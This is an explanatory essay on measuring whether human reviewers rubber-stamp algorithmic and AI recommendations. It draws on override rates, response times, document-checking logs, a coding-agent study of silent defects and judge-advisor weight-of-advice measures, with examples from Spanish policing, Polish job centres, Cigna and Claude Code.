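VioGén is not accurate enough to explain the agreement by itself. *Protocol for the police gender violence risk assessment (VPR4.0)* (2019) followed 7,147 new complaints for 320 days, during which police recorded new violence in 14.3%. The tool had rated 79% of those cases as risky, but also 65% of the others. Its AUC was 0.62, which means it would score a random case with new violence above a random case without it about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. AlgorithmWatch reports that an earlier study by the tool's own team found AUCs between 0.658 and 0.8. Both studies evaluated later versions of the tool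 than the one behind the 95% agreement rate.

The only failures officers could have corrected were cases rated below the cut-off in which violence followed, about 3% of the total. Officers overrode 5% of ratings, so the lower bound on the share of decisions that repeat an error is zero. They could in principle have caught every one of those cases or none of them. The tool's rating and the outcome failed to match in about 59% of cases, and counting every mismatch as an error would raise the bound to 54%. But nearly all of these mismatches involve women rated at risk whom nobody was recorded as attacking again, perhaps because the police protected them. Those ratings aren't clearly errors, and officers couldn't have lowered them anyway.

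Poland's job centres had a lower override rate, and there is clearer evidence of why. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get, and a clerk could accept or refuse the result. Early statistics indicated that clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 results, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. The main reason was that they lacked time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

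The quality of the tool can't reasonably explain this agreement. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, argue that the tool failed basic methodological standards because the data about unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers misapplied a psychometric model and adjusted the formula to fit their prior assumptions instead of the results. Their criticism doesn't include an error rate, but if the algorithm had put 10% of people in the wrong category, the bound implies that clerks would have let through at least nine-tenths of those mistakes.

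Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, traditionally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate is higher than the Spanish one, but the job is quite different. Anthropic takes the rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If at least 97% of the commands were safe, a perfectly attentive user would also approve at least 97%. Calculating the bound requires the share of commands that deserved rejection, which Anthropic doesn't give for ordinary use.

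Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise inattention, since it was announcing an automated check that replaces most of the prompts. Its better evidence is the comparison with whole plans. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to say no. One reading is that people examine plans but approve commands with little scrutiny. But plans also leave more room for disagreement about what the user wants, and a user may reject one just to have it adjusted. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. A developer who has corrected the plan may have decided, reasonably or not, that the commands need no further review.

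### What else moves the rate

An agreement rate can change without any change in reviewers' independence, most commonly because the mix of cases changes. Suppose a reviewer working alone is right on 98% of simple claims and 70% of disputed ones, while the system is right on 99% and 60%. If their errors are unrelated within each type of claim, they will agree on 97% of the simple claims and 54% of the disputed ones. Their overall agreement rate will be 76% if half the claims are simple, and 93% if nine-tenths are. A difference between two teams' override rates might therefore reflect only the share of disputed claims each team receives.

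The insurer can also change the override rate by choosing which claims people review. Suppose it sends them only the 200 claims about which the system is least confident, and these contain 60 of the system's 100 errors. Our reviewer who works alone would override 38% of these claims, compared with 26% of all 1,000, though she would be judging exactly as before. Her override rate would cover only those 200 claims, leaving out the 40 errors in the 800 that nobody reviews.

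This problem is messier with coding agents because users decide for themselves which commands to review. Anthropic reports that about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written rules that approve certain shell commands in advance, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that clicking "approve" all day is tiresome. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see, and would be higher if it included commands approved in advance. But users who have automated the routine commands should be left with more doubtful ones, which makes a 97% approval rate harder to excuse for them than for new users.

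A reviewer may also disagree and keep quiet. The Home Office officials had a small reason to keep quiet, because they had to explain rejections but not acceptances, and the Polish clerks had a larger one. EDPS says that operators can exercise real control only if they don't fear consequences from their employer for overriding. Under such conditions, a low override rate still shows that the institution's review step corrects little, but it is poor evidence of what the reviewers think. Training them to be more sceptical would probably make them unhappier without leading to more overrides.

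The log also misses some corrections. In *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, a trade article in People Managing People, the enterprise architect Kaan Esendemir says that organisations usually record the final outcome of an override but not always the disagreement. A claims reviewer might accept a recommendation to pay and then halve the amount. A Spanish officer who thinks a woman is in more danger than the system will estimate could mark a borderline indicator as present. The system would then compute a higher risk level, and the officer would appear to agree with it. An organisation using override rates has to decide in advance whether such changes count, and its software has to record both the original recommendation and the final version.

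The same article proposes that managers count the overrides in three important workflows over six months. It says a count of zero most likely means either that the system has been practically faultless or that the authority to override exists only on paper. The exercise is useful, but these two explanations leave out the careful reviewer who reads every file and still has good reason to accept every recommendation. If the system is known to make mistakes, a count of zero does show that the review isn't correcting any of them.

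### Are the overrides good ones?

In a yes-or-no task, every override either corrects an error or introduces one, so if all errors matter equally, a reviewer's overrides improve accuracy overall only when more than half of them are right. Only 80 of the 260 overrides by the claims reviewer who works alone are right, so they reduce accuracy overall. But 260 overrides chosen at random would correct only 26 errors, so her judgment does help identify wrong recommendations, though not reliably enough to justify an override every time she disagrees.

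In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American bail courts where an algorithm recommended whether to release defendants before trial and judges could override it. If a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody can observe whether he would have misbehaved, so they used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to estimate the missing outcomes. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Most chose their overrides no better than at random.

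So most of these judges' overrides were a sign of causal independence in some cases, but the judges used that independence poorly. An auditor who only counted overrides might have praised a judge whose overrides were no better than random. The successful minority shows that the information needed to improve on the algorithm existed. Angelova and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that the better judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to highly salient events.

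*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) offers more encouraging evidence from a child-welfare hotline, where staff use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault had made the tool display wrong scores for some reports. The researchers calculated the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval. The staff didn't know about the fault, so they must have been relying on something besides the displayed score.

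These findings are compatible because the two studies use different standards. The bail study tests whether judges predict defendants' behaviour better than a working algorithm. The child-welfare study tests whether staff noticed when a score differed from what the same tool should have produced. That is easier, because a badly wrong input may produce a score that looks odd beside the rest of the file. The child-welfare study doesn't show that staff were right about the children. But it is more relevant to an organisation worried about rubber-stamping, because workers who had stopped reading the reports could not have adjusted to the errors.

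People can also use the wrong criteria to decide which recommendations to override. EDPS describes a study by Gaudeul and colleagues in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with help from an AI system designed to reduce bias and some with one that was not. The professionals followed the fair recommendations no more than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If an employer scored overrides by how well they served its own interests, the same people could score very well.

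### Changes over time and between kinds of case

A rising agreement rate might mean that reviewers are getting tired or complacent, that they have learned how good the system is, or that the system has improved. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline points to fatigue or habit, because the commands were dangerous throughout. An agreement rate from ordinary work can't separate these causes.

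An approval rate can also miss a change in how people supervise. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), another Anthropic publication, reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. With experience, some supervision evidently shifts from approving actions to watching and stepping in, but approval data alone would show only the drop in approvals. These figures don't show whether the shift catches more errors, since an interruption may just add an instruction the user forgot.

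A change in the agreement rate is most informative when the system's accuracy changes and the reviewer isn't told. By the formula above, the agreement rate of a reviewer who works alone falls by 2h − 1 percentage points for each point of accuracy the system loses. With h at 80%, this is 0.6 points, which accounts for the 12-point drop after the faulty update in the previous section. The same update would lower the agreement rate of the reviewer who copies on 88% of claims by only about 1.4 points, from 97% to 95.6%, which an insurer could easily mistake for noise. The test depends on audits to establish that the system got worse, and it works only if the cases stay much the same.

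Override rates can also be compared across groups of claims at a single point in time. An attentive reviewer should override more often on the kinds of claim the system more often gets wrong. On the 200 low-confidence claims and the 800 others, the reviewer working alone would override 38% and 23% respectively, whereas the partial copyist would override about 4% and 3%. A flat override rate across groups with very different error rates is therefore a reason to investigate further. A rate that rises with the error rate is weaker evidence of independent judgment. If the screen displays the system's confidence, a reviewer could reject the low-confidence recommendations without opening the files, and her overrides would still follow the system's errors quite well.

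A minimum override rate, meant to make reviewers think, can make their decisions less accurate. Suppose the insurer required a rate of 10%, the same as the system's error rate. The copyist could comply by rejecting every tenth recommendation. On average she would correct 10 errors and overturn 90 correct recommendations, and her accuracy would fall from 90% to 82%. The careful reviewer who had found 30 decisive mistakes would have to override another 70 recommendations without a good reason to disagree. If she picked them at random, her accuracy would fall from 93% to about 87%.

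An override quota would do more harm as the AI system improved. If the system had a 1% error rate and reviewers had to override 10% of its recommendations, at least 9% of all decisions would be overrides of correct recommendations. Reviewers who know they are being scored can also meet the quota by overriding every tenth recommendation and accepting the rest, without basing any decision on the case file.

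## What do response times and checking behaviour show?

Software can usually record how long each claim was on a reviewer's screen and which documents she opened before she decided. These records are evidence about whether she checked anything, but they can't measure whether her judgment was causally independent of the AI's recommendation.

### Too fast to have read the file

Response times are most useful for identifying decisions made too quickly for the reviewer to have read the file, because this requires no theory of how she thinks. If nobody can open and read a claim file in less than 30 seconds, a reviewer who decides a claim within five seconds of first seeing it has not based her decision on the file.

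The best-known review times come from the American health insurer Cigna. Its PxDx system compares the procedure on a medical bill with the patient's diagnosis and sends mismatches to a company doctor, who signs the refusal. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), a ProPublica news article based on internal company documents, reported that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, averaging 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that it took about 10 seconds to submit 50 refusals.

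An average of 1.2 seconds doesn't mean that every claim took 1.2 seconds. A doctor might have studied one claim for a minute and then signed hundreds of others together. But the average still limits how many files the doctors can have read. If reading a file takes at least m seconds and the average time per claim is t, then

share of files read ≤ t / m

because reading any more would have taken longer than the total time available. With t at 1.2 seconds and m at 30, the doctors can have read at most 4% of the files, or 12,000 of the 300,000. An insurer can apply the same limit to its own reviewers even if they work in batches, provided that its software captures all the time they spend on claims.

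Cigna calls the figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides of a lawsuit set out their positions, but it offers no other figure there. It says its doctors could approve a refusal after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. A press release from Cigna (2023) describes PxDx as code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". The company also says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims, so doctors see only the rest. Doctors receive no more than 50 claims at a time, according to Becker's in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. At 1.2 seconds per claim, a batch of 50 would take one minute.

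The two sides disagree partly about what a doctor has to read. An experienced doctor might recognise a familiar pair of codes in a second or two, which is consistent with the average of 1.2 seconds, but she could hardly verify the match in that time. Cigna says more than 200 diagnosis codes justify a vitamin D test, so a doctor who spent about a second on such a claim was almost certainly trusting the software to have searched the list correctly.

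Comparing codes also can't reveal every mistake. Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. ProPublica reports that an outside doctor eventually read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. One case can't establish how often this happens. But an organisation that wants to set a minimum review time first has to decide which documents a reviewer must read, which it can't determine from response times alone.

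The lawsuit similarly concerns who made the decisions. Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), held that Cigna could not reasonably read this promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It allowed the patients to proceed with their claim that Cigna had breached its duties to members, but dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. A refusal can be correct even if no doctor really made it, so the patients may be able to win on the breach of duty without showing that they were owed payment.

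At that stage, a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling is not a finding about how long the doctors took. In what appears to be the same case, Cigna members asked a California federal court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) describes an earlier order that set the trial for 30 November 2027.

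### Where to set the floor

Researchers who study educational tests have a better way to set a time threshold than guessing thirty seconds, because they have long had to deal with students who don't try. Wise and Kong (2005), in *Response Time Effort*, studied computer-based tests that had little consequence for the students. They gave each question a time threshold below which a student could not have read and considered it, and called any faster answer a rapid guess. A student's effort score was the share of questions on which she took longer than the threshold.

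Wise and Kong checked whether their thresholds were arbitrary by comparing students' accuracy with chance. Answers given faster than the threshold were right roughly as often as guessing would predict, while slower answers were right much more often. A threshold set too high would also count as guesses the answers of quick students who had read the question, which would raise the accuracy of the supposed guesses above chance.

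An insurer would have to change this check before using it because a claims reviewer, unlike a student who is guessing, can see a recommendation. If she accepts every recommendation without reading the claims, she will be right 90% of the time, so high accuracy on very fast decisions isn't evidence that she read them.

The insurer should look instead at whether she overrides wrong recommendations more often than correct ones. Suppose she decides 400 of the 1,000 claims in less than 10 seconds, and the system is wrong on 40 of those. An audit finds that she overrode one of the 40 wrong recommendations and nine of the 360 correct ones, which is 2.5% of each. These overrides are no better than random, so 10 seconds is a plausible floor. She takes between 10 and 60 seconds over another 300 claims, and overrides nine of the 30 wrong recommendations (30%) and 27 of the 270 correct ones (10%), so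 she is using something that helps her find errors. Her accuracy is nevertheless lower on these claims, at 84% compared with 88%, because she overturns more correct recommendations than wrong ones, so the insurer would be misled if it set the floor by accuracy.

Catching or missing a single wrong recommendation makes a large difference when there are only 40, so the insurer would have to pool data from many weeks or many reviewers. It would also need separate floors for a two-page file and a 60-page one. It should set them low, because wrongly accusing a reviewer of not reading a file is serious. With low floors, however, it will not detect a reviewer who opens each file, waits a minute and accepts the recommendation.

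### Slow decisions and careful ones

A longer response time can mean that the options seemed close, so it isn't reliable evidence of more thought. Psychologists have made this inference about moral choices, arguing that if people are quicker to be generous than to be selfish, generosity must be intuitive and selfishness must take deliberation. Krajbich and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, objected that people also decide faster when one option seems clearly better to them. In the models these researchers use, a person accumulates evidence for each option until one is far enough ahead, which takes longer when the options are close.

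Krajbich and colleagues found that neither selfish nor unselfish choices were systematically faster in two datasets once they accounted for how strongly people preferred one option. They could also make the link between speed and selfishness appear, disappear or reverse by changing the choices on offer. Response time alone is therefore weak evidence of the kind of thinking behind a decision.

The same problem could mislead an auditor of claims. In the earlier example, half the claims were simple and half were disputed, and a reviewer working alone would agree with the system on 97% of the simple ones and 54% of the disputed ones. If she took one minute over a simple claim and three over a disputed one, she would average 103 seconds on the claims where she and the system agree and 173 seconds where they differ. She never saw a recommendation, so the difference arises only because disputed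 claims take longer and produce more disagreement. An auditor might still conclude that she skims whenever she likes the recommendation.

Response times also depend on experience. Someone who has handled water-damage claims for 20 years may spot a suspicious invoice faster than a new colleague. If the insurer ranked its staff's carefulness by time per claim, she might appear to be the least careful.

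Logged response times may also fail to measure how long a review took. A reviewer who reads 20 files in the morning and enters all 20 decisions before lunch will have 20 very short times in the log. Another may leave a claim open while she takes a phone call, which makes the logged time longer. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. A log of that session would show a long interval between the request and the approval.

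Rejecting a recommendation often takes longer for clerical reasons. Home Office officials have to give an explanation only when they reject a recommendation, so rejections would take them longer even if they gave every case the same thought. An organisation can remove this distortion by stopping the clock when the reviewer chooses "accept" or "reject" and timing the form separately.

Times above the floor are more informative when we check whether they vary with the material. A reviewer who reads the files should take longer over a 60-page file than over a two-page one. If her times hardly change with the length of the file, she probably isn't reading most of the material. Because this compares each reviewer only with herself, it doesn't penalise experts for being fast. It isn't conclusive, because long files take longer to load, and an expert may know that only three pages ever matter.

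Organisations that collect response times mostly do so for purposes other than measuring independence. ProPublica describes a monthly scorecard that Cigna gave its medical directors, showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. A reviewer who receives one has good reason to think her employer wants speed.

### What did the reviewer look at?

A record of which documents a reviewer opened is closer to what an organisation wants to know, but counting them isn't enough. Suppose the system recommends refusing a claim because the policy lapsed before the repair. To verify this, the reviewer needs the policy's end date, the date of the damage and the record of any renewal payment. If she opens only 12 photographs of the kitchen ceiling, her log will show a lot of activity, but she won't have checked any of these.

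Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, measured how thoroughly people verified an automated aid's diagnoses. They had 24 people supervise a simulated technical process in which the aid diagnosed faults and recommended what to do about them. Participants could call up data about the process, and the researchers compared the data each person looked at with the data needed to fully verify each diagnosis.

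Participants generally checked less than they needed to. Those who followed the aid's wrong diagnoses tended to be the ones who had checked least, but not everyone who checked too little made this mistake. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more. Insufficient checking made errors more likely, and measuring it revealed the habit even when the aid was right and no harm resulted. An organisation that looks only at outcomes can't detect this habit until something goes wrong.

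To use the same method, the insurer would have to list the evidence needed to check each type of recommendation. This would take a lot of work, but an experienced assessor could probably do it for the 20 most common reasons for refusal. A harder problem is that the list depends on the system's stated reason. If the system recommends payment because the invoice total is within the policy limit, the reviewer only has to check the total and the limit. A reviewer could check both, get a perfect score, and still pay a forged invoice.

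A reviewer can't open information that the software doesn't provide. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims sent to them for refusal lacked basic information such as the patient's race and gender. If an insurer scored such a doctor by the share of *available* information she opened, she could score 100% without being able to judge the case.

Full verification may also be the wrong standard. In *Attention and complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued that researchers too readily call people complacent for missing a fault. Someone watching several instruments will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears, even if she divides her time among them perfectly. To show that she is complacent, we have to work out how often she should check and show that she checks less often.

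Suppose a full check of a claim costs $10 of the reviewer's time and always gives the right answer, and each uncorrected error costs $150. In the earlier example, the 200 claims about which the system was least confident contained 60 errors. Checking them all would cost $2,000 and prevent $9,000 in losses. The other 800 claims contained 40 errors, so checking them would cost $8,000 and prevent only $6,000 in losses. The best policy is therefore to check the first 200 and accept the rest unread. A reviewer who did this would verify only a fifth of the claims and let through 40 errors, but she would not be complacent by Moray and Inagaki's standard.

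The answer depends on the cost of an error. If an uncorrected error cost more than $200, she should check every claim. Someone has to decide what an error costs, and a patient whose treatment depends on the claim might choose a higher figure than the insurer. An insurer may also owe each claimant a proper review whatever it costs, as the plaintiffs in the Cigna case argue, so the optimal checking rate is a standard for efficiency and doesn't settle whether the review is fair.

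People can also look at the right evidence without using it. Manzey and colleagues (2012), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found that some people followed a wrong recommendation after looking at data that contradicted it. They suggest that a person may notice the contradiction but discount it, perhaps because the aid has been right so often before, or may look at the data without taking them in. In either case, a log of opened documents would record a complete verification, and training the person to open more documents would not help.

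### Thirty-six programmers and an AI agent

The main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* shows that even a lot of checking can be ineffective. Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent, which wrote each function directly into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent. Their code had to pass a set of automated tests before they could submit it. The researchers told participants in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functionality.

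In two of the six tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it had an obvious fault that made the tests fail. In the other two the code passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements, which the study calls a silent defect. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

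One recording was unusable, which left 71 silent-defect tasks. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them, or 39%. The researchers went through the messages, tests and edits in each task to see how far participants had got in their checking. Participants did three tasks, saw their results, and then did three more, so the table shows the two rounds separately.

| What the participant did | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) | Both rounds (71 tasks) |
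|---|---|---|---|
| Some check beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Fixed it by any route | 10 | 18 | 28 |

An employer who counted any extra checking by the programmer as a review would have counted 92% of these tasks as reviewed, but fewer than half of those ended with the defect fixed. In 23 tasks the checking was only generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Mitchell and colleagues mention research in which experienced developers likewise assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

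In five tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. Manzey and colleagues saw something similar with their simulated process. In another four tasks, participants recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

The comparison between rounds also suggests that the amount of activity is a poor measure of review. Participants fixed far more defects in the second round, after seeing their results, but they were no more likely to do any extra checking. They seem to have improved mainly by choosing better checks and understanding the results of those checks. The increases in recognising and fixing defects remain after adjustment for the task, but the increase in task-specific checks is small enough to be due to chance.

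The most informative rows of the table are hard to reproduce at work. The researchers knew what the defect was, so they could say whether a given test would have exposed it. An employer doesn't know what the defect is unless it planted the error itself. It could still count the written requirements that a programmer never tested, much as an insurer could count the necessary documents that its reviewer never opened. Even this takes judgment. When a second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the material, the two researchers agreed 75% of the time.

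The results also depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed the billing defect in nine of 12 tasks, but only one of 12 fixed a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Beginners may have looked as hard as the others but not known what to look for. Nobody in the study wrote the same functions without an agent, so we can't tell whether the agent's code changed what participants would have done.

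### Did the careful ones take longer?

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. They spent 62% of their time without typing on the tasks where they fixed it, compared with 43% on the others. Other measures of activity, such as typing speed and how far the cursor moved, did not distinguish the two sets of tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that participants may have spent the pauses reading the code and thinking about the requirements.

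However, part of the five-minute gap may be time spent on repairs. The study timed whole tasks, and people who found a defect still had to correct it and test the correction, while those who missed it just handed in the work. If repairs explain the gap, the longer times are a result of catching errors and not evidence of more checking.

The published averages allow a rough test. Multiplying the average times by the shares spent typing and not typing gives about 6.7 minutes without typing and 4.1 minutes typing for people who fixed the defect, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 minutes for people who didn't. More than four of the five extra minutes passed without typing, so correcting the code by hand can't account for much of the gap. But participants could also ask the agent to make the correction, and they wouldn't have been typing while they waited for it or read the new version. Repair may have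 been quick, because the corrections were small (the timetable defect was using "less than or equal to" in place of "less than"). I would guess it wasn't quick in some of the harder tasks, but the study doesn't time repair separately.

 Someone who needed several attempts at a correction could have spent minutes on it.

The tasks with correct code are a cleaner test because they needed no repairs. If the people who took longer on correct code also caught more silent defects in other tasks, they probably spent the extra time checking. An insurer could run a similar test by seeing whether a reviewer's average time on correctly accepted claims predicts how many errors she catches on other claims.

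When tasks differ, the time people spend is a poor guide to whether they fix a defect, even if it includes the time spent fixing it. Participants averaged 8.7 minutes on the timetable task, where almost nobody fixed the defect, and 6.1 minutes on the billing task, where most people did.

Attention may also change quickly from one task to the next. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, a reviewer's average time over a week would hide it.

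### Gaze, pulse and self-reports

Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes. Across all the silent-defect tasks, their eyes came to rest less often when they fixed the defect (147 times per minute) than when they missed it (167). But among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, their eyes came to rest more often in the task where they fixed it. The first comparison probably reflects differences between people, so an employer that used it to judge individual tasks could easily mistake fixed defects for missed ones and vice versa. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish fixed defects from missed ones. These results do little to justify the intrusion of monitoring a claims reviewer's eyes or pulse.

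Asking participants how confident they were worked no better. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, so a manager who re-examined only the tasks rated 3 or below would have found nine of the 43 misses. Seeing their first-round results didn't noticeably change participants' confidence.

Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked was more useful. The average rating was 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The 16 people with one success and one failure rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, when they succeeded. But people who usually gave themselves high ratings did not generally check more than others. A manager could perhaps learn something when a reviewer rates herself less thorough than usual, but not by comparing her rating with a colleague's. Finding a defect may also make people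 think afterwards that they were thorough.

These participants had no job to protect. In Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews before the experiment, one person admitted to knowingly skipping checks, and another said they might not even notice skipping them when busy. An employee might not admit to her manager that she knowingly skips checks, and she could not report skipping those she didn't notice she had missed.

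### Written reasons

A written reason may not show that a reviewer thought about a case, even though writing one seems to require it. In Van Terheyden's dispute with Cigna, the first refusal letter called the test not medically necessary, and the doctor who signed it refused about 60,000 claims in a single month, according to ProPublica. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, Cigna defends its PxDx letters by saying that they give specific reasons, including the coverage policy behind each refusal. But software that has found a mismatch can supply the relevant policy automatically, in which case the letter would read the same whether or not the doctor had looked at the claim.

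When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no previous vitamin D deficiency. Citing the records is some evidence that a person looked at them. It is a poor reason, since van Terheyden could hardly have documented a deficiency without a test, but an auditor who scored reasons by specificity would have rated it highly.

A reviewer's reason for a decision is more informative if it includes a relevant fact from the file that the recommendation didn't mention, such as an invoice dated two days before the policy began. An auditor can check such a fact quickly. But reviewers can now have a language model read the file and write a specific, accurate reason for them. The log of opened documents helps a little, because a reviewer who cites the date on an invoice she never opened must have got it from somewhere else.

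## How far do reviewers move from their first judgment after seeing the AI's answer?

A reviewer can record her first judgment, see the AI's recommendation and then record her final decision. This measures the recommendation's influence more directly than a log of times and opened documents, which can't show what she would have decided without it. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, with the person as judge and the AI as advisor. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately, 20 of which used this kind of design. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so experiments with doctors are especially useful here.

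### Moving between two numbers

Suppose the reviewer has to estimate a repair cost. The usual measure of how far she moves is the weight of advice:

(final − first) / (advice − first)

If she first estimates $100, the AI suggests $200 and she ends at $150, the weight is 50/100, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she kept her own figure, and 1 means she adopted the AI's. The weight can also fall outside this range. It would be 1.2 if she ended at $220 and −0.1 if she ended at $90. It is undefined when her first estimate equals the AI's, because the denominator is zero, and unstable when the two are close. If she moved from $199 to $195 after the AI suggested $200, her weight would be −4, although she moved by only $4. Researchers often replace values outside the range with 0 or 1, which can hide how strongly people reacted.

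Reviewers with the same average weight can use the AI's answers very differently. A reviewer who moves halfway towards the AI's answer on every claim averages 0.5, and so does one who copies it on half the claims and ignores it on the rest. Only the second might be rubber-stamping, so an insurer should look at the individual values.

It is also hard to say what weight would be too high. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues summarise, people move about 30% of the way towards advice on average, whereas moving 50% would generally be rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent. But 50% is right only if the adviser is about as accurate as the person. If their errors are unrelated and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is

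(reviewer's typical error)² / [(reviewer's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

A reviewer who is typically wrong by $20, using an AI that is typically wrong by $10, should give the AI's answer a weight of 400/500, or 0.8. If her first estimate is $100 and the AI's answer is $200, she should move to $180. Stopping at $150 would show too little reliance on the AI.

When the pathology experts studied by Rosbach and colleagues estimated tumour-cell percentages again with the AI's figure in view, their average weight was 0.51 on a modified measure:

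|final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

This modified measure always lies between 0 and 1, but it ignores the direction of the movement. An expert who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 46% and then answers 34% has moved away from the advice. Her ordinary weight is −1, but the modified measure gives 6/18, or 0.33, the same as if she had moved a third of the way towards the advice.

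A statistical model that predicted the final estimate from the two earlier ones, and so took account of direction, gave the expert's own estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44. When the experts had only 10 seconds for each image, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. However, no group repeated the task without the AI. People who judge the same image twice often give different answers, and the AI's estimate contains information about the image that one imprecise human estimate lacks. The AI's estimate would therefore help predict an expert's second answer even if she never saw it. Hurried estimates are probably less precise, which could also explain some of the rise under time pressure. The AI very likely influenced these experts, but the 0.44 weight may overstate its influence.

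### Switching between yes and no

For yes-or-no decisions, the simplest measure is the switch fraction, the share of decisions that the reviewer changes after seeing the recommendation. It measures how often she changes her mind but not whether the change was correct.

Rosbach and colleagues counted the good and bad changes separately. Some DNA tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so each estimate implies a yes or a no. In 67 of the 560 estimates that experts made with the AI, they switched from one side of the 25% threshold to the AI's side. These switches corrected a mistake in 29 cases and overturned a correct first judgment in 38, so by this measure they did slightly more harm than good. The experts' estimates were still closer to the truth on average when they had the AI. This is possible because an estimate can become more accurate and still cross to the wrong side of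 the threshold, as when an expert moves from 40% to 24% and the truth is 26%.

The study's 7% rate of automation bias is these 38 cases divided by all 560. But an expert could make this error only if her first judgment was right and the AI was wrong, and many of the 560 cases didn't meet both conditions. If a quarter of the 560 did, experts abandoned their correct judgment in 27% of those cases. The 7% figure is a reasonable measure of how often this error occurs in the whole workload, but it understates how often experts gave up a correct judgment when the AI contradicted it.

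Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates, and *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) gives formulas for them. The correct-switch rate, which Schemmer's group calls relative AI reliance, covers cases where the reviewer was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of those cases in which the reviewer switches to the right answer. The correct-retention rate, or relative self-reliance, covers cases where the reviewer was right at first and the AI was wrong, and is the share in which the reviewer keeps the right answer.

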